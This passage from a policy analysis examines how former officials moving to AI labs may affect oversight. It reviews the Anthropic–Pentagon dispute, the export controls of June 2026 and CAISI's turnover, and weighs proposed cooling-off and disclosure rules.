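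The result shows that one relationship can account for about a quarter of a former staffer's market value. The remaining 76% reflects other contacts as well as expertise. The result doesn't show that the relationship changed any law. Clients may overestimate what access achieves, or pay mainly to find out what a committee is planning.

Contacts may well be worth more in AI than in established industries, because so much depends on a few officials and unpublished procedures. They can also lose that value suddenly if one of those officials resigns.

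The finding applies most directly to the labs' registered lobbyists, but access can also help advisers who never lobby. A friend in government may tell an adviser what worries a department, and the adviser can pass it on to the lab if the information isn't confidential. Repeating the study for advisers would be almost impossible at present, because the original relied on public lobbying reports, which don't cover them.

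### Contracts and share prices

Other research suggests that former officials' knowledge is also valuable to the companies that hire them. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) traced the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 firms. More than half of the firms had at least one such person who had worked in one of 187 federal agencies. Firms became more likely to win government contracts after they appointed a former regulator who had left the agency within the previous two years. Emery and Faccio interpret this as a sign that the appointees brought useful knowledge.

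The timing fits that interpretation, since knowledge of an agency goes out of date, but contacts fade too. A company that already plans to bid for government work also has a good reason to hire someone who understands it, so some of the extra contracts might have come without the hire.

AI labs sell to the government, so this finding applies to them better than results about rule-making do. Paul Nakasone, who joined OpenAI's board soon after leaving the National Security Agency, is a recent official in a top position, but that doesn't show he helped OpenAI win any contract. The company agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network about 20 months after he joined. By then its models had improved a great deal, and the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, a rival supplier. The finding applies less to outside advisers, such as the members of Anthropic's council, because they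 don't hold top corporate positions.

An appointment that helps a lab win government contracts may weaken oversight, even if the official brings only knowledge. The more a department relies on a lab's models, the more it would lose from a rule that took them out of service. A former official can therefore affect scrutiny by helping a department adopt a product, without ever discussing regulation. None of these studies measures this effect, which would be just as strong if the lab's ordinary sales staff had helped the department instead.

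Investors also seem to value former officials. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) covers financial firms that hired from bodies such as the Federal Reserve and the SEC between 2001 and 2015. On the day a hire was announced, the firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6% more than its industry's, and by 0.8% more when the hire joined the board or became one of the top three executives. Investors may have expected favours from the regulator or better management of risk, and the rise alone does not show which.

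Anthropic has been a listed company since November 2026, so researchers could in principle look for similar share price reactions to its appointments, though they would need many appointments to study. A 0.6% rise in the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion is $9 billion, but share prices often move by 0.6% on an ordinary day for no clear reason. The study of financial firms could find such a small effect only by averaging over many announcements.

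### Information and the framing of AI policy

Former officials can also help a company decide how to present a problem. Suppose a lab wants to avoid a rule that would delay its next model. An adviser who once worked in national security might suggest describing the delay as an advantage for China instead of complaining about the cost, which few officials would care about. She would also know which facts would persuade her old department. The argument may be sound. But if labs can afford such advisers and their critics cannot, officials will hear the labs' concerns argued more convincingly than the critics'.

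Early evidence suggests that experts on AI policy worried more about this kind of influence than about job moves. In the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held, the channels of industry influence that came up most often were these:

| Channel | Interviews in which it came up |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or deciding which issues government considers | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
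| Control of the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Status, which makes officials defer to prestigious people | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The revolving door isn't among these six. That may understate its importance, because people who move between government and industry can carry out most of the six. A former White House adviser is well placed to suggest which issues deserve attention, and a former prime minister brings status. The experts reported what they noticed in early 2024, so their answers are a reasonable guide to where to look but don't measure what changed policy.

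A newer study by Birhane and colleagues, which analysed 100 news articles, found a broadly similar pattern. The largest groups of influence mechanisms involved companies framing the debate and avoiding existing law. Almost half of the articles contained a narrative that, in the researchers' view, served to justify industry influence. The most common narratives were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that rules are red tape (15). The researchers found about three mechanisms per article in early 2025, up from about two in the periods they sampled from late 2023 and 2024.

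These counts depend heavily on judgement. Two researchers read each of the 100 articles separately before agreeing on a final version. Their initial choices of mechanisms matched exactly for only 21 articles and did not overlap at all for 35. Some of the narratives may also be true. Some regulation does stifle innovation, and an official can repeat that view because she believes it. Above all, the articles cannot show whether a former official supplied the argument or whether it would have spread anyway.

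Officials also see evidence from sources other than companies. When a US agency asks for public comments, anyone can send it research or legal arguments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the comments that American AI policymakers received and reports that universities, public bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law than other commenters did. In open proceedings, this eases one fear about capture, that officials will see only the facts a rich industry gives them, though a citation in a comment doesn't prove that anyone read it.

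The White House's unpublished testing framework had no open proceeding, however, so universities could not comment on a draft. A lab with a former White House official on its staff could make an informed guess about its contents. If former officials do change scrutiny by supplying information and arguments, they probably have the most effect in private discussions, where their new employers face the least competition from other groups' arguments and researchers have the least evidence to study.

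## Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic had ties to both parties when it fell out with the Trump administration. Half of the partisan figures on its advisory council had become known for working with Republicans. On 13 February 2026 it appointed to its board Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House. Two weeks later Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and that evening OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon.

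Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar models to the US government, so comparing them is a rough test of whether political ties reduce scrutiny. The table lists Anthropic's main appointments alongside what officials and courts did.

| Date | Anthropic's appointments | Government and court actions |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Several former Biden officials join | The Pentagon starts using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude models for national security work |
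| July–August 2025 | Advisory council of eleven (August) | The Pentagon signs an agreement worth up to $200 million (July); a second agreement offers Claude to all three branches of government (August) |
| Autumn 2025 | Rishi Sunak becomes an adviser | David Sacks accuses the company of fearmongering; the Pentagon asks it to drop its limits on use |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins the board (13th) | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products (27th) |
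| March 2026 | | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws (3rd); a judge suspends most of the measures (26th) |
| April 2026 | | An appeals court leaves the other designation in force (8th); White House officials meet Anthropic's chief executive (17th) |
| May 2026 | James Baker joins as strategist-in-residence | |
| June 2026 | | The Commerce Department imposes export controls (12th) and lifts them about two weeks later |
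| August 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar takes charge of global affairs | The judge strikes down one designation (27th) |
| September 2026 | Sihao Huang and Matt Clifford join | The appeals court upholds the other designation (25th) |

The dates give little support to the idea that appointments led to favorable treatment. The Pentagon signed its agreement a month before Anthropic announced the council, and the government took its harshest actions when the council and Liddell were already in place. But nobody knows what the government would have done without the appointments.

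### The break with the Pentagon

The Pentagon was satisfied with Anthropic for most of 2025. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and officials did not treat those limits as a security risk.

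The dispute began that autumn over terms for GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract, so every supplier faced the same demand, whatever its politics.

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sarah Heck, its head of policy. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's worries understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept and said he would designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused. He warned that he might also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential.

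Varnham O'Regan reports that Anthropic had promoted Heck after dropping its 2025 plan to put a Republican in charge of government relations. Hegseth might have been more receptive to a Republican, but that person would have faced the same contract clause.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The government then took four actions against the company, which people often run together.

| Action | What it did | Position after 25 September 2026 |
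|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out | A district judge has blocked it |
| Hegseth's order, 27 February | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense | The same judge has blocked it |
| Designation under section 3252 of title 10, 3 March | Excluded Anthropic from purchases for national security systems, such as those for intelligence or weapons | The same judge has struck it down |
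| Designation under section 4713 of title 41, 3 March | Excluded Anthropic from military contracts under a separate supply-chain law | An appeals court has upheld it |

Within days of Trump's order, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies cancelled or cut off access to Claude. More than a hundred corporate customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

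In court the government described its powers more narrowly than Hegseth had online. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department said contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon. They could also use it, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

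### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. She also found that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government's whole written case was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. The morning after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

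The federal appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the other designation in September, ruling two to one that Hegseth could reasonably exclude a supplier that had refused the Pentagon's terms. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

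The same three judges had already refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts.

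Trump appointed both judges in the majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Joe Biden appointed Lin. Politics may explain part of the disagreement, but a Republican president also appointed Henderson, and the two courts applied different laws.

Neither ruling depended on whom Anthropic employed. In his memo, Michael gave four reasons why he thought the risk had grown: the limits on use, a supposed demand for a say in operations, hostile publicity, and an executive's question about how the military had used Claude. Trump's and Hegseth's posts were far more political. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and its people "leftwing nut jobs", but did not mention anyone's past work for Biden.

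It is also debatable whether any of this counts as oversight. The Pentagon was trying to remove safety limits that Anthropic had set on Claude, and it punished the company for keeping them. It was not checking whether Claude was dangerous. If Anthropic's advisers had talked Hegseth out of the designation, they would have softened the punishment without weakening any safety check.

### Sacks and the former Biden staff

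Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, attacked Anthropic several months before the Pentagon did. In autumn 2025 he accused it of trying to manipulate the government through "fearmongering" about AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He said the company was pursuing regulatory capture by exaggerating dangers to win rules that would hurt start-ups. Around the same time, Semafor reported that the White House was unhappy with Anthropic's ethical objections to some government uses of its models, including surveillance.

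The company's hiring of former Biden staff added to the suspicion. Trump's AI officials had resented those hires since early 2025, and a critic could easily connect the two complaints by saying that the people who wrote Biden's AI policy had moved to the company that wanted more of the same policy.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) made a more detailed allegation of improper influence. It concerned Jason Matheny, who held senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. The newspaper used freedom of information requests to show that he had recruited staff through a little-known law, and reported that they later pushed for policies Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. Some people called this a conflict of interest.

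Money from an investor's charity can affect which experts a government hears from, but the allegation is about people who entered government from a nonprofit, not officials whom Anthropic later paid. Matheny left the White House before Anthropic had released a product. People who already worried about AI were also likely to join such a nonprofit and favour strict rules, even without a company's encouragement. Showing improper influence would require evidence that Anthropic or its investor asked for a particular policy, or that the staff would otherwise have opposed it.

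Amodei answered Sacks publicly in October 2025. He argued that AI should be a matter of policy, not party politics, and pointed to the company's defense work and its support for much of Trump's AI Action Plan. He was blunter in an internal memo of 27 February 2026, which a news site obtained. According to Lin's order, he told staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its red lines.

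Amodei's explanation of Anthropic's trouble with officials is bound to flatter the company, but Sacks agreed with him that its support for regulation was a main cause. They disagreed about whether that support was sincere. Anthropic's hiring of former Biden staff doesn't settle the question, because the company might have hired them to win strict rules for its own benefit or because it shared their view of the danger of AI.

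### The export controls of June 2026

Relations recovered quickly after the Pentagon dispute, and Anthropic's technology contributed more to the recovery than any visible appointment. On 7 April the company announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and said it would share it for defensive work. It had already briefed several agencies. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that on 17 April Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, was planning to ask Amodei about the model. Lin's order quotes a description of Amodei's talks with senior officials that day as "productive and constructive". According to news reports, the National Security Agency was using Mythos around then, although it is part of the Pentagon, which had just designated Anthropic a risk.

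The same model also made the government more nervous. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that by 1 May the administration's hands-off approach to AI was breaking down as models grew more powerful.

The next crisis came in June. According to Axios' *They screwed us*, the White House first threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had cut it off without needing a threat. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He was worried that users could "jailbreak" Mythos and Anthropic's other new model, Fable, by getting round the safeguards that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks and other harm.

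The following night, the Commerce Department imposed the controls, which restricted foreign access. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. As far as anyone knows, the government had never before forced a leading American lab to withdraw a model on safety grounds.

The two sides gave very different accounts of what went wrong:

| | Administration officials | Anthropic and a source close to it |
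|---|---|---|
| Releasing Fable | The company knew that a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway | The government had explicitly approved the release |
| Response to Amazon's report | It insisted at first that there was no real issue | It never refused to fix the problem |
| Trump's June order on cyber risks | It failed to "honor" the order | It had always worked closely with the government on access to Mythos |

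Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side on the technical question. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told PBS that many cybersecurity specialists who had seen Amazon's report thought that other models could do the same things and that the government had overreacted. Sy and Hudgins report that dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter against the controls. Amazon's findings were not public, so outsiders could not check either view.

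The most consequential contact in the affair came from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who did not need a former official to reach the Treasury. Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors. Jassy may have had good reason to worry, but the case shows that a list of advisers is a poor guide to who has access to government.

Anthropic's contacts, by contrast, did not prevent a bad misunderstanding with the administration. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that the two sides seemed to "speak in different languages". Anthropic then made things worse by enlisting a cybersecurity expert whom officials regarded as a "radical Democrat". Liddell, on Anthropic's board, and several well-connected Republicans on its council could presumably have warned against this, but either nobody asked them or their advice did not help.

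Public reports credit engineers with the repair work. Anthropic sent three senior technical staff to the Commerce Department and arranged meetings with the CIA and the White House science adviser. *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department lifted the controls after about two weeks. Anthropic said that researchers at CAISI, the department's testing unit, had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the models may have been safe enough before the government acted. Liddell or a council member could still have helped in private.

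Relations stayed calmer over the summer, though the easing was uneven and the Pentagon took little part in it. In early August Trump met leading AI companies while Senate Democrats complained of "unpredictable" governance, according to Gioino's *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (2026). When Lin ruled for Anthropic later that month, the company said it wanted to work "productively with the government", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In September Anthropic lost in the appeals court, and Hegseth celebrated the ruling online with "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk". That month the company also hired Huang, who had led an AI team at the White House.

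### Collin Burns and Chris Fall at CAISI

Collin Burns may have lost the post of CAISI director in April 2026 because he had worked at Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for the company. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic, and reports that he held the job for four days.

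The Commerce Department gave no such reason. Mitchell reported that month that an official had thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman praised the "scientific leadership" of Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. By the department's account, Burns was still going through the hiring process and had never become director.

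The department did not explain why it changed direction, so both accounts could be true, but the Post's version explains more. The department knew about Burns's scientific record when it chose him, so that record is unlikely to have changed its mind a few days later. The White House, however, might well have learned of his Anthropic job late. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and none of these accounts suggests that anyone objected to that.

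If the Post is right, Burns's tie to one lab reduced the government's ability to scrutinise all of them, because he was one of the few candidates with inside knowledge of frontier models. Excluding him might have been reasonable if he had kept a financial interest in Anthropic, but the usual remedy for that is recusal, in which an official stands aside from decisions about a former employer. CAISI could then still have used his judgement on the other labs.

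Fall resigned as head of CAISI in July, after about three months, and nobody has given a reason, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026). He had been holding technical meetings in Washington during the dispute over Fable, but no public evidence connects the dispute to his resignation. Arvind Raman became acting director while also running the standards agency to which CAISI belongs.

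### The halt to published evaluations

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House to ask about reports that it had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help researchers and companies, and asked officials to let CAISI publish where possible.

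Trump's executive order of 2 June had already made an important part of testing secret. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

Secrecy has a legitimate purpose here, since a public report on how to defeat a model's safeguards could help attackers. But that does not justify withholding everything CAISI used to publish. The two evaluations Budd cited compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American ones or warned of the DeepSeek models' weaknesses. Publishing these evaluations served American interests as the administration described them.

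No public evidence suggests that any lab asked for the halt. American labs might welcome it because secret tests cannot embarrass them in front of customers, but a lab that does well in tests loses a useful endorsement. Within weeks of the reported halt, Anthropic was citing CAISI's tests in its own defense. The halt also applied to every lab, so one company's political ties are a poor explanation for it.

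### OpenAI over the same months

OpenAI won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and Anthropic won one of the same size a month later. On 27 February 2026, hours after Anthropic lost its place at the Pentagon, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that his company would step in, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026). OpenAI and the Pentagon said their deal included a layer of safeguards, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described to his staff as "safety theater".

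The Pentagon deal brought OpenAI criticism from its users, but no designation and no export controls. OpenAI's connections may not explain this, because most of its prominent hires from Trump's second administration came later. Dean Ball joined in July 2026, Thomas Lind in the autumn and Dan Driscoll in November, more than eight months after the deal.

None of the three could have helped win the February deal from inside OpenAI. Nakasone was on OpenAI's board by then, but he had left government under Biden, and Anthropic had comparable people on its council. The three may affect later deals, and Gwanhoo Lee of American University told Rogelberg that Driscoll's new role could raise concerns about conflicts of interest.

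OpenAI also had former Biden staff, and the Revolving Door Project's tracker lists more of them there than at Anthropic. This shows that hiring Biden's staff was not enough to make the Trump administration angry at a company. It doesn't show that OpenAI had closer ties to Democrats, because OpenAI is the larger company and some of the staff may have joined after February.

By July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Both labs also had testing agreements with CAISI. The clearest difference between the labs is in punishment. The public cannot compare them on routine testing because CAISI's results are secret.

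OpenAI also had advantages unrelated to hiring former officials. Altman announced Stargate, a huge data centre project, beside Trump at the White House in January 2025, and OpenAI avoided a public quarrel like Anthropic's with Sacks. Above all, it reached an agreement with the Pentagon when Anthropic would not.

### Why the government treated the labs differently

Partisan hostility explains some of what happened. Trump's officials resented Anthropic's Biden hires, the White House reportedly removed Burns over his old job, and the choice of a "radical Democrat" expert hurt the company in June. When government is polarised, a tie that would have helped a company under one president can hurt it under the next. But the Pentagon and the government's central purchasing agency both signed agreements with Anthropic in the summer of 2025, after the hires that annoyed officials. The company's politics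 did not stop the government from buying its models until the two sides disagreed over how to use them.

Policy disagreement better explains how the dispute began. Anthropic refused a clause that Hegseth demanded of all suppliers, and other frontier labs made new deals with the Pentagon after the break. A lab's willingness to accept the clause therefore predicts its treatment in February better than its list of former officials does. The severity of the response is harder to explain this way, because the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic, while the appeals court accepted their security reasons for the designation it was considering.

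The models' capabilities mattered more in June. Ramkumar told PBS that the release of Mythos had changed the whole conversation about regulation in Washington. The White House later controlled access to OpenAI's models too, which suggests that it would have tightened control over some lab in 2026 whatever the labs' politics. Anthropic may have been affected first partly because its model alarmed officials before OpenAI's did.

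Officials also had their own ambitions and quarrels, so an adviser with excellent access to one might have had little effect on another. Axios reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had seemed out of favour until the export controls put him back at the centre of AI policy. Bessent was arguing with the National Cyber Director over who should lead the response. Hegseth openly disdained Anthropic, while a source close to the administration's thinking called Bessent "the more reasonable actor".

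Disputes may also lead to appointments, if companies hire in response to pressure. Anthropic had been negotiating with the Pentagon for more than two months when Liddell joined its board, though the company also had business reasons for choosing him. Cuéllar arrived during the court cases. Some observers see the labs' recruitment of officials as an attempt to influence regulation, according to Financial News (2026).

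Comparisons between AI labs can mislead when labs hire former officials because they are under pressure. The labs that hire the most could go on to face the most trouble even if every official helped, just as people who take heart medicine have more heart attacks than people who don't, because doctors prescribe it to those at risk. It is impossible to tell from Anthropic's record alone whether its advisers were useless or were useful in a very difficult year.

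My best reading would be too confident if it named a single cause, but some causes fit more of the events than others.

The Pentagon dispute began with a disagreement about the terms of use, and the June dispute began with fear of what Mythos and Fable could do. Public criticism and poor personal relations probably made both worse. Partisan hiring looks like a lesser cause, except in Burns's case.

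### What a comparison of two companies can show

Political ties do not reliably protect a lab. Anthropic had senior Republicans on its board and council and still became the first American lab to lose its models to export controls. The comparison with OpenAI, which also hired from Biden's administration, is evidence against the claim that hiring from one party is enough to make the other party punish a company.

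Comparing two companies cannot show how much difference ties usually make. Anthropic and OpenAI differed in their contract terms, public statements, leaders' relations with Trump and the timing of their most alarming models, so several explanations fit equally well. Adding Google, xAI and Meta would help a little, but there are too few frontier labs for the statistical methods that economists used on patent examiners.

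The public record is also more likely to show conflicts than successes achieved in private. If a former official had persuaded the White House to drop a planned restriction on OpenAI, there might have been no letter, lawsuit or news story. Anthropic's failures are visible because the government acted, but any successes its advisers had would be just as hard to see. The lack of public action against OpenAI could mean that its contacts were effective, that it gave officials less cause for concern, or that it agreed to what they wanted.

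The US government can treat an AI company harshly without scrutinizing it closely. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's most powerful models offline. That same month, it reportedly stopped its testing unit from sharing findings about any company's models with the public.

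## Proposals to tighten the rules and their costs

Stricter rules on former officials' jobs would have changed little of what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, which depended more on contract terms and the models' abilities than on anyone's career. The case for reform rests on specific gaps in the rules. Most of the proposals were written with ministers, lobbyists and defense contractors in mind, so it isn't obvious what each would do at an AI lab.

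### A longer or later cooling-off period

In 2021, Britain's Committee on Standards in Public Life, since replaced by the Ethics and Integrity Commission, recommended that the government be able to ban former ministers and officials from lobbying for up to five years instead of two. Rishi Sunak could then have been banned until July 2029, though this would make little difference while he is an MP, because MPs may not lobby for pay. A longer ban would matter more for someone like Dan Driscoll, who will be allowed to approach the Pentagon's career civil servants for OpenAI from September 2027. The Pentagon plans its budgets about two years ahead, so it will still be spending money under plans made while he ran the Army.

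Even if the ban were longer, anyone who waited before taking a job would have less of it left. A less common idea is to count the ban from the day the job begins, but this has no obvious sponsor in either country.

| Person | Left office | Job began | Two years from leaving | Two years from starting the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak, Anthropic | July 2024 | October 2025 | July 2026 | October 2027 |
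| Michael Potter, UKAI | November 2024 | March 2026 | November 2026 | March 2028 |
| George Osborne, OpenAI | July 2016 | December 2025 | July 2018 | December 2027 |

Osborne's case shows why a later start needs an outer limit. Without one, the rule would restrict people whose inside knowledge went out of date years ago. A version limited to jobs taken within two years of leaving office would cover Sunak and Potter but not Osborne. Like any time limit, it would also let a minister avoid the rule by waiting just over two years.

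The main objection to counting restrictions from the start of a former minister's new job is that her inside information starts going out of date when she leaves office, whenever the job begins. The rules could address this by counting limits on advice from her departure and limits on contacting the government from the start of the job, since a company gains nothing from her friendships in government until it employs her.

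### Extending bans to behind-the-scenes help

American law mostly lets a former official coach a company's staff for a meeting that she is barred from attending. Joe Biden's ethics pledge barred his senior appointees from giving such help for a year after they left office, and Congress could pass a similar ban for everyone who faces a cooling-off period. Campaigners at the Quincy Institute and POGO are trying to keep the narrower limits on the Pentagon's former leaders.

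A general ban would have kept Jon Tester, in his work for Anthropic, from telling its lobbyists before January 2027 which senators to see or what to say to them. Other members of the council would have had to do that instead, and Anthropic would have had less reason to want a senator who had just left office.

The best objections are that private advice is hard to police and that a broad ban could stop former officials from using their general experience. But a rule can be narrower than that. The British conditions on Sunak barred him from advising on government bids and contracts but left him free to discuss geopolitics. An American rule could forbid advisers from helping with a particular request to their old department or chamber, and still let them explain how a spending bill moves through Congress.

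Enforcement would remain weak, but investigators could demand the emails, calendars and drafts that companies keep after receiving a complaint. Congress could also ask AI labs for a statement about their advisers, like the one defense contractors already make about former Pentagon officials.

### Publishing pay, duties and contacts

Transparency International UK wants the British and Scottish governments to close the loopholes that keep much lobbying off the public record. Closing them would let people find out when Osborne had phoned a minister for OpenAI, but not what Anthropic pays its advisory council, because the campaign is mostly about contacts with government.

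A fuller rule would require the company to name the former senior officials it pays, give their fees in broad bands, describe their work and list the serving officials they contact on its behalf. In the United States, the Foreign Agents Registration Act already requires much of this from people who do political work for foreign governments. They must file their contracts, their income from the work and their contacts with officials.

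Readers of Anthropic's August 2025 announcement would then have known whether the eleven council members were paid and which of them worked on policy. The public would also have learned at the start, rather than three months later, that Anthropic was paying Sunak in shares.

Companies could fairly object that such a list would reveal their plans to competitors and invite false accusations. If it showed that a former minister had called the Treasury a month before a favourable decision, readers might assume that the call caused the decision. Publishing only fee bands and short descriptions would deal with most of the concern about competitors. The risk of false accusations is real, but secrecy also encourages suspicion, and a complete list would include the calls that led to nothing. Disclosure would place a relatively small burden on public bodies because it leaves everyone free to take any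 job.

### Legal force for the British rules

The Committee on Standards in Public Life also recommended in 2021 that the Business Appointment Rules become legally enforceable. In July 2023 Sunak's government promised to bind ministers to them through a legal deed, but it had not done so when it lost office a year later. The Ethics and Integrity Commission and Isabel Doverty, ACOBA's last chair, also want stronger sanctions. In *Advising on exits*, Stuart (2025) wrote that the government had asked the Civil Service Commission, which she leads, to recommend how to strengthen the rules, and that it would consult people in early 2026.

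Legal force would have made Sunak's conditions enforceable without changing their content. If he had broken them, which nobody has suggested he did, a court could have ordered him to stop approaching ministers, or a regulator could have fined him in proportion to his pay. The law could also have let someone inspect the internal procedures that Anthropic promised to set up. In France, by contrast, Cédric O could not simply ignore the decision that kept him off the board of Atos.

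Pat McFadden, the minister who planned ACOBA's closure, was more worried about delay. Markson reports that he thought a quicker and simpler system would lead to fewer breaches because people would have less reason to avoid it. Legal penalties could give people more reason to avoid it if every applicant hired a lawyer and every decision took longer. ACOBA was already struggling with its caseload. After a record year, it still handled 235 cases in its last six months.

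According to Markson, Doverty proposed a minimum set of conditions for everyone, which officials could waive or add to in unusual cases. Most of the conditions set for Sunak and Potter were alike, so an official could have issued them within days and spent the time saved on the hard parts of each case. Penalties are also easier to defend when people know in advance what the rules require.

### Barring evaluators from the labs they assessed

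None of the changes so far would stop a government tester from taking a job at a lab whose model she has just examined. The 2021 British report came closest to proposing a ban when it recommended barring applicants from jobs with a company for two years if they had "significant and direct responsibility" for policy, regulation or contracts relevant to it. Read broadly, this rule might have kept Sunak from joining Anthropic until July 2026, because AI policy was so much his own project.

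American banking law has a narrower rule of this kind. Under a 2004 reform, a federal examiner who led a bank's supervision for at least two months of their final year in the job may not accept pay from that bank for a year after leaving. Congress passed the reform after the examiner in charge of Riggs Bank in Washington took a job at the bank.

A similar rule for AI might have delayed Elizabeth Kelly's move from the US AI Safety Institute to Anthropic. A two-year bar covering directors as well as testers would have kept her out of the company until February 2027. Nothing suggests that she favoured Anthropic in office, and her job there has little to do with testing, so in her case the rule would have restricted her work with no obvious benefit.

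The benefit would come from changing what testers expect while they are still in government. The invented tester could expect to gain $20,000 by dropping a worrying result, against an expected penalty of $15,000. If the extra pay from the lab job came in equal parts over the next five years, a one-year bar would remove a fifth of it and lower the expected gain to $16,000, which is still more than the penalty. A two-year bar would lower the gain to $12,000, making leniency a losing choice. But the bar would also reduce the reward for impressing a lab by being strict, so Che's argument for letting regulators move to industry is also an argument against the bar.

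A ban on joining firms they had assessed would restrict CAISI testers more than bank examiners. An examiner who cannot join one bank can try thousands of others. But a CAISI tester may have worked on models from every leading American lab within a year, so the ban would exclude her from nearly the whole frontier industry. CAISI could assign each tester to one or two labs, though fewer of its staff could then compare the labs' models.

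The government could instead pay departing staff to wait before joining a lab. If five of CAISI's roughly 30 staff left for labs each year, and each received $200,000 for a one-year wait, the total would be $1 million. That is small for the federal government but a tenth of CAISI's budget, so the money would have to come from outside that budget. Pay would also not make up for the whole loss, because frontier models change so quickly that a year away could make a tester noticeably worse at her job, unless she spent it doing similar work at a university or nonprofit.

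### Do strict rules keep people out of government?

Officials often say that rules on jobs after government discourage good candidates, but they seldom offer evidence. McFadden cited no study for his claim that Britain's system puts people off, and he complained more about delay than strictness. The Pentagon made a similar claim in 2026 when it asked Congress to loosen its rules. Both made the claim while arguing for changes they wanted, but it may still be true.

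The evidence about politicians is better. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (2023), by Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, compared American states that restricted lobbying by former legislators at different times. After a state did so, fewer new candidates ran for its legislature and sitting members were less likely to leave. So these laws can reduce the number of people willing to serve.

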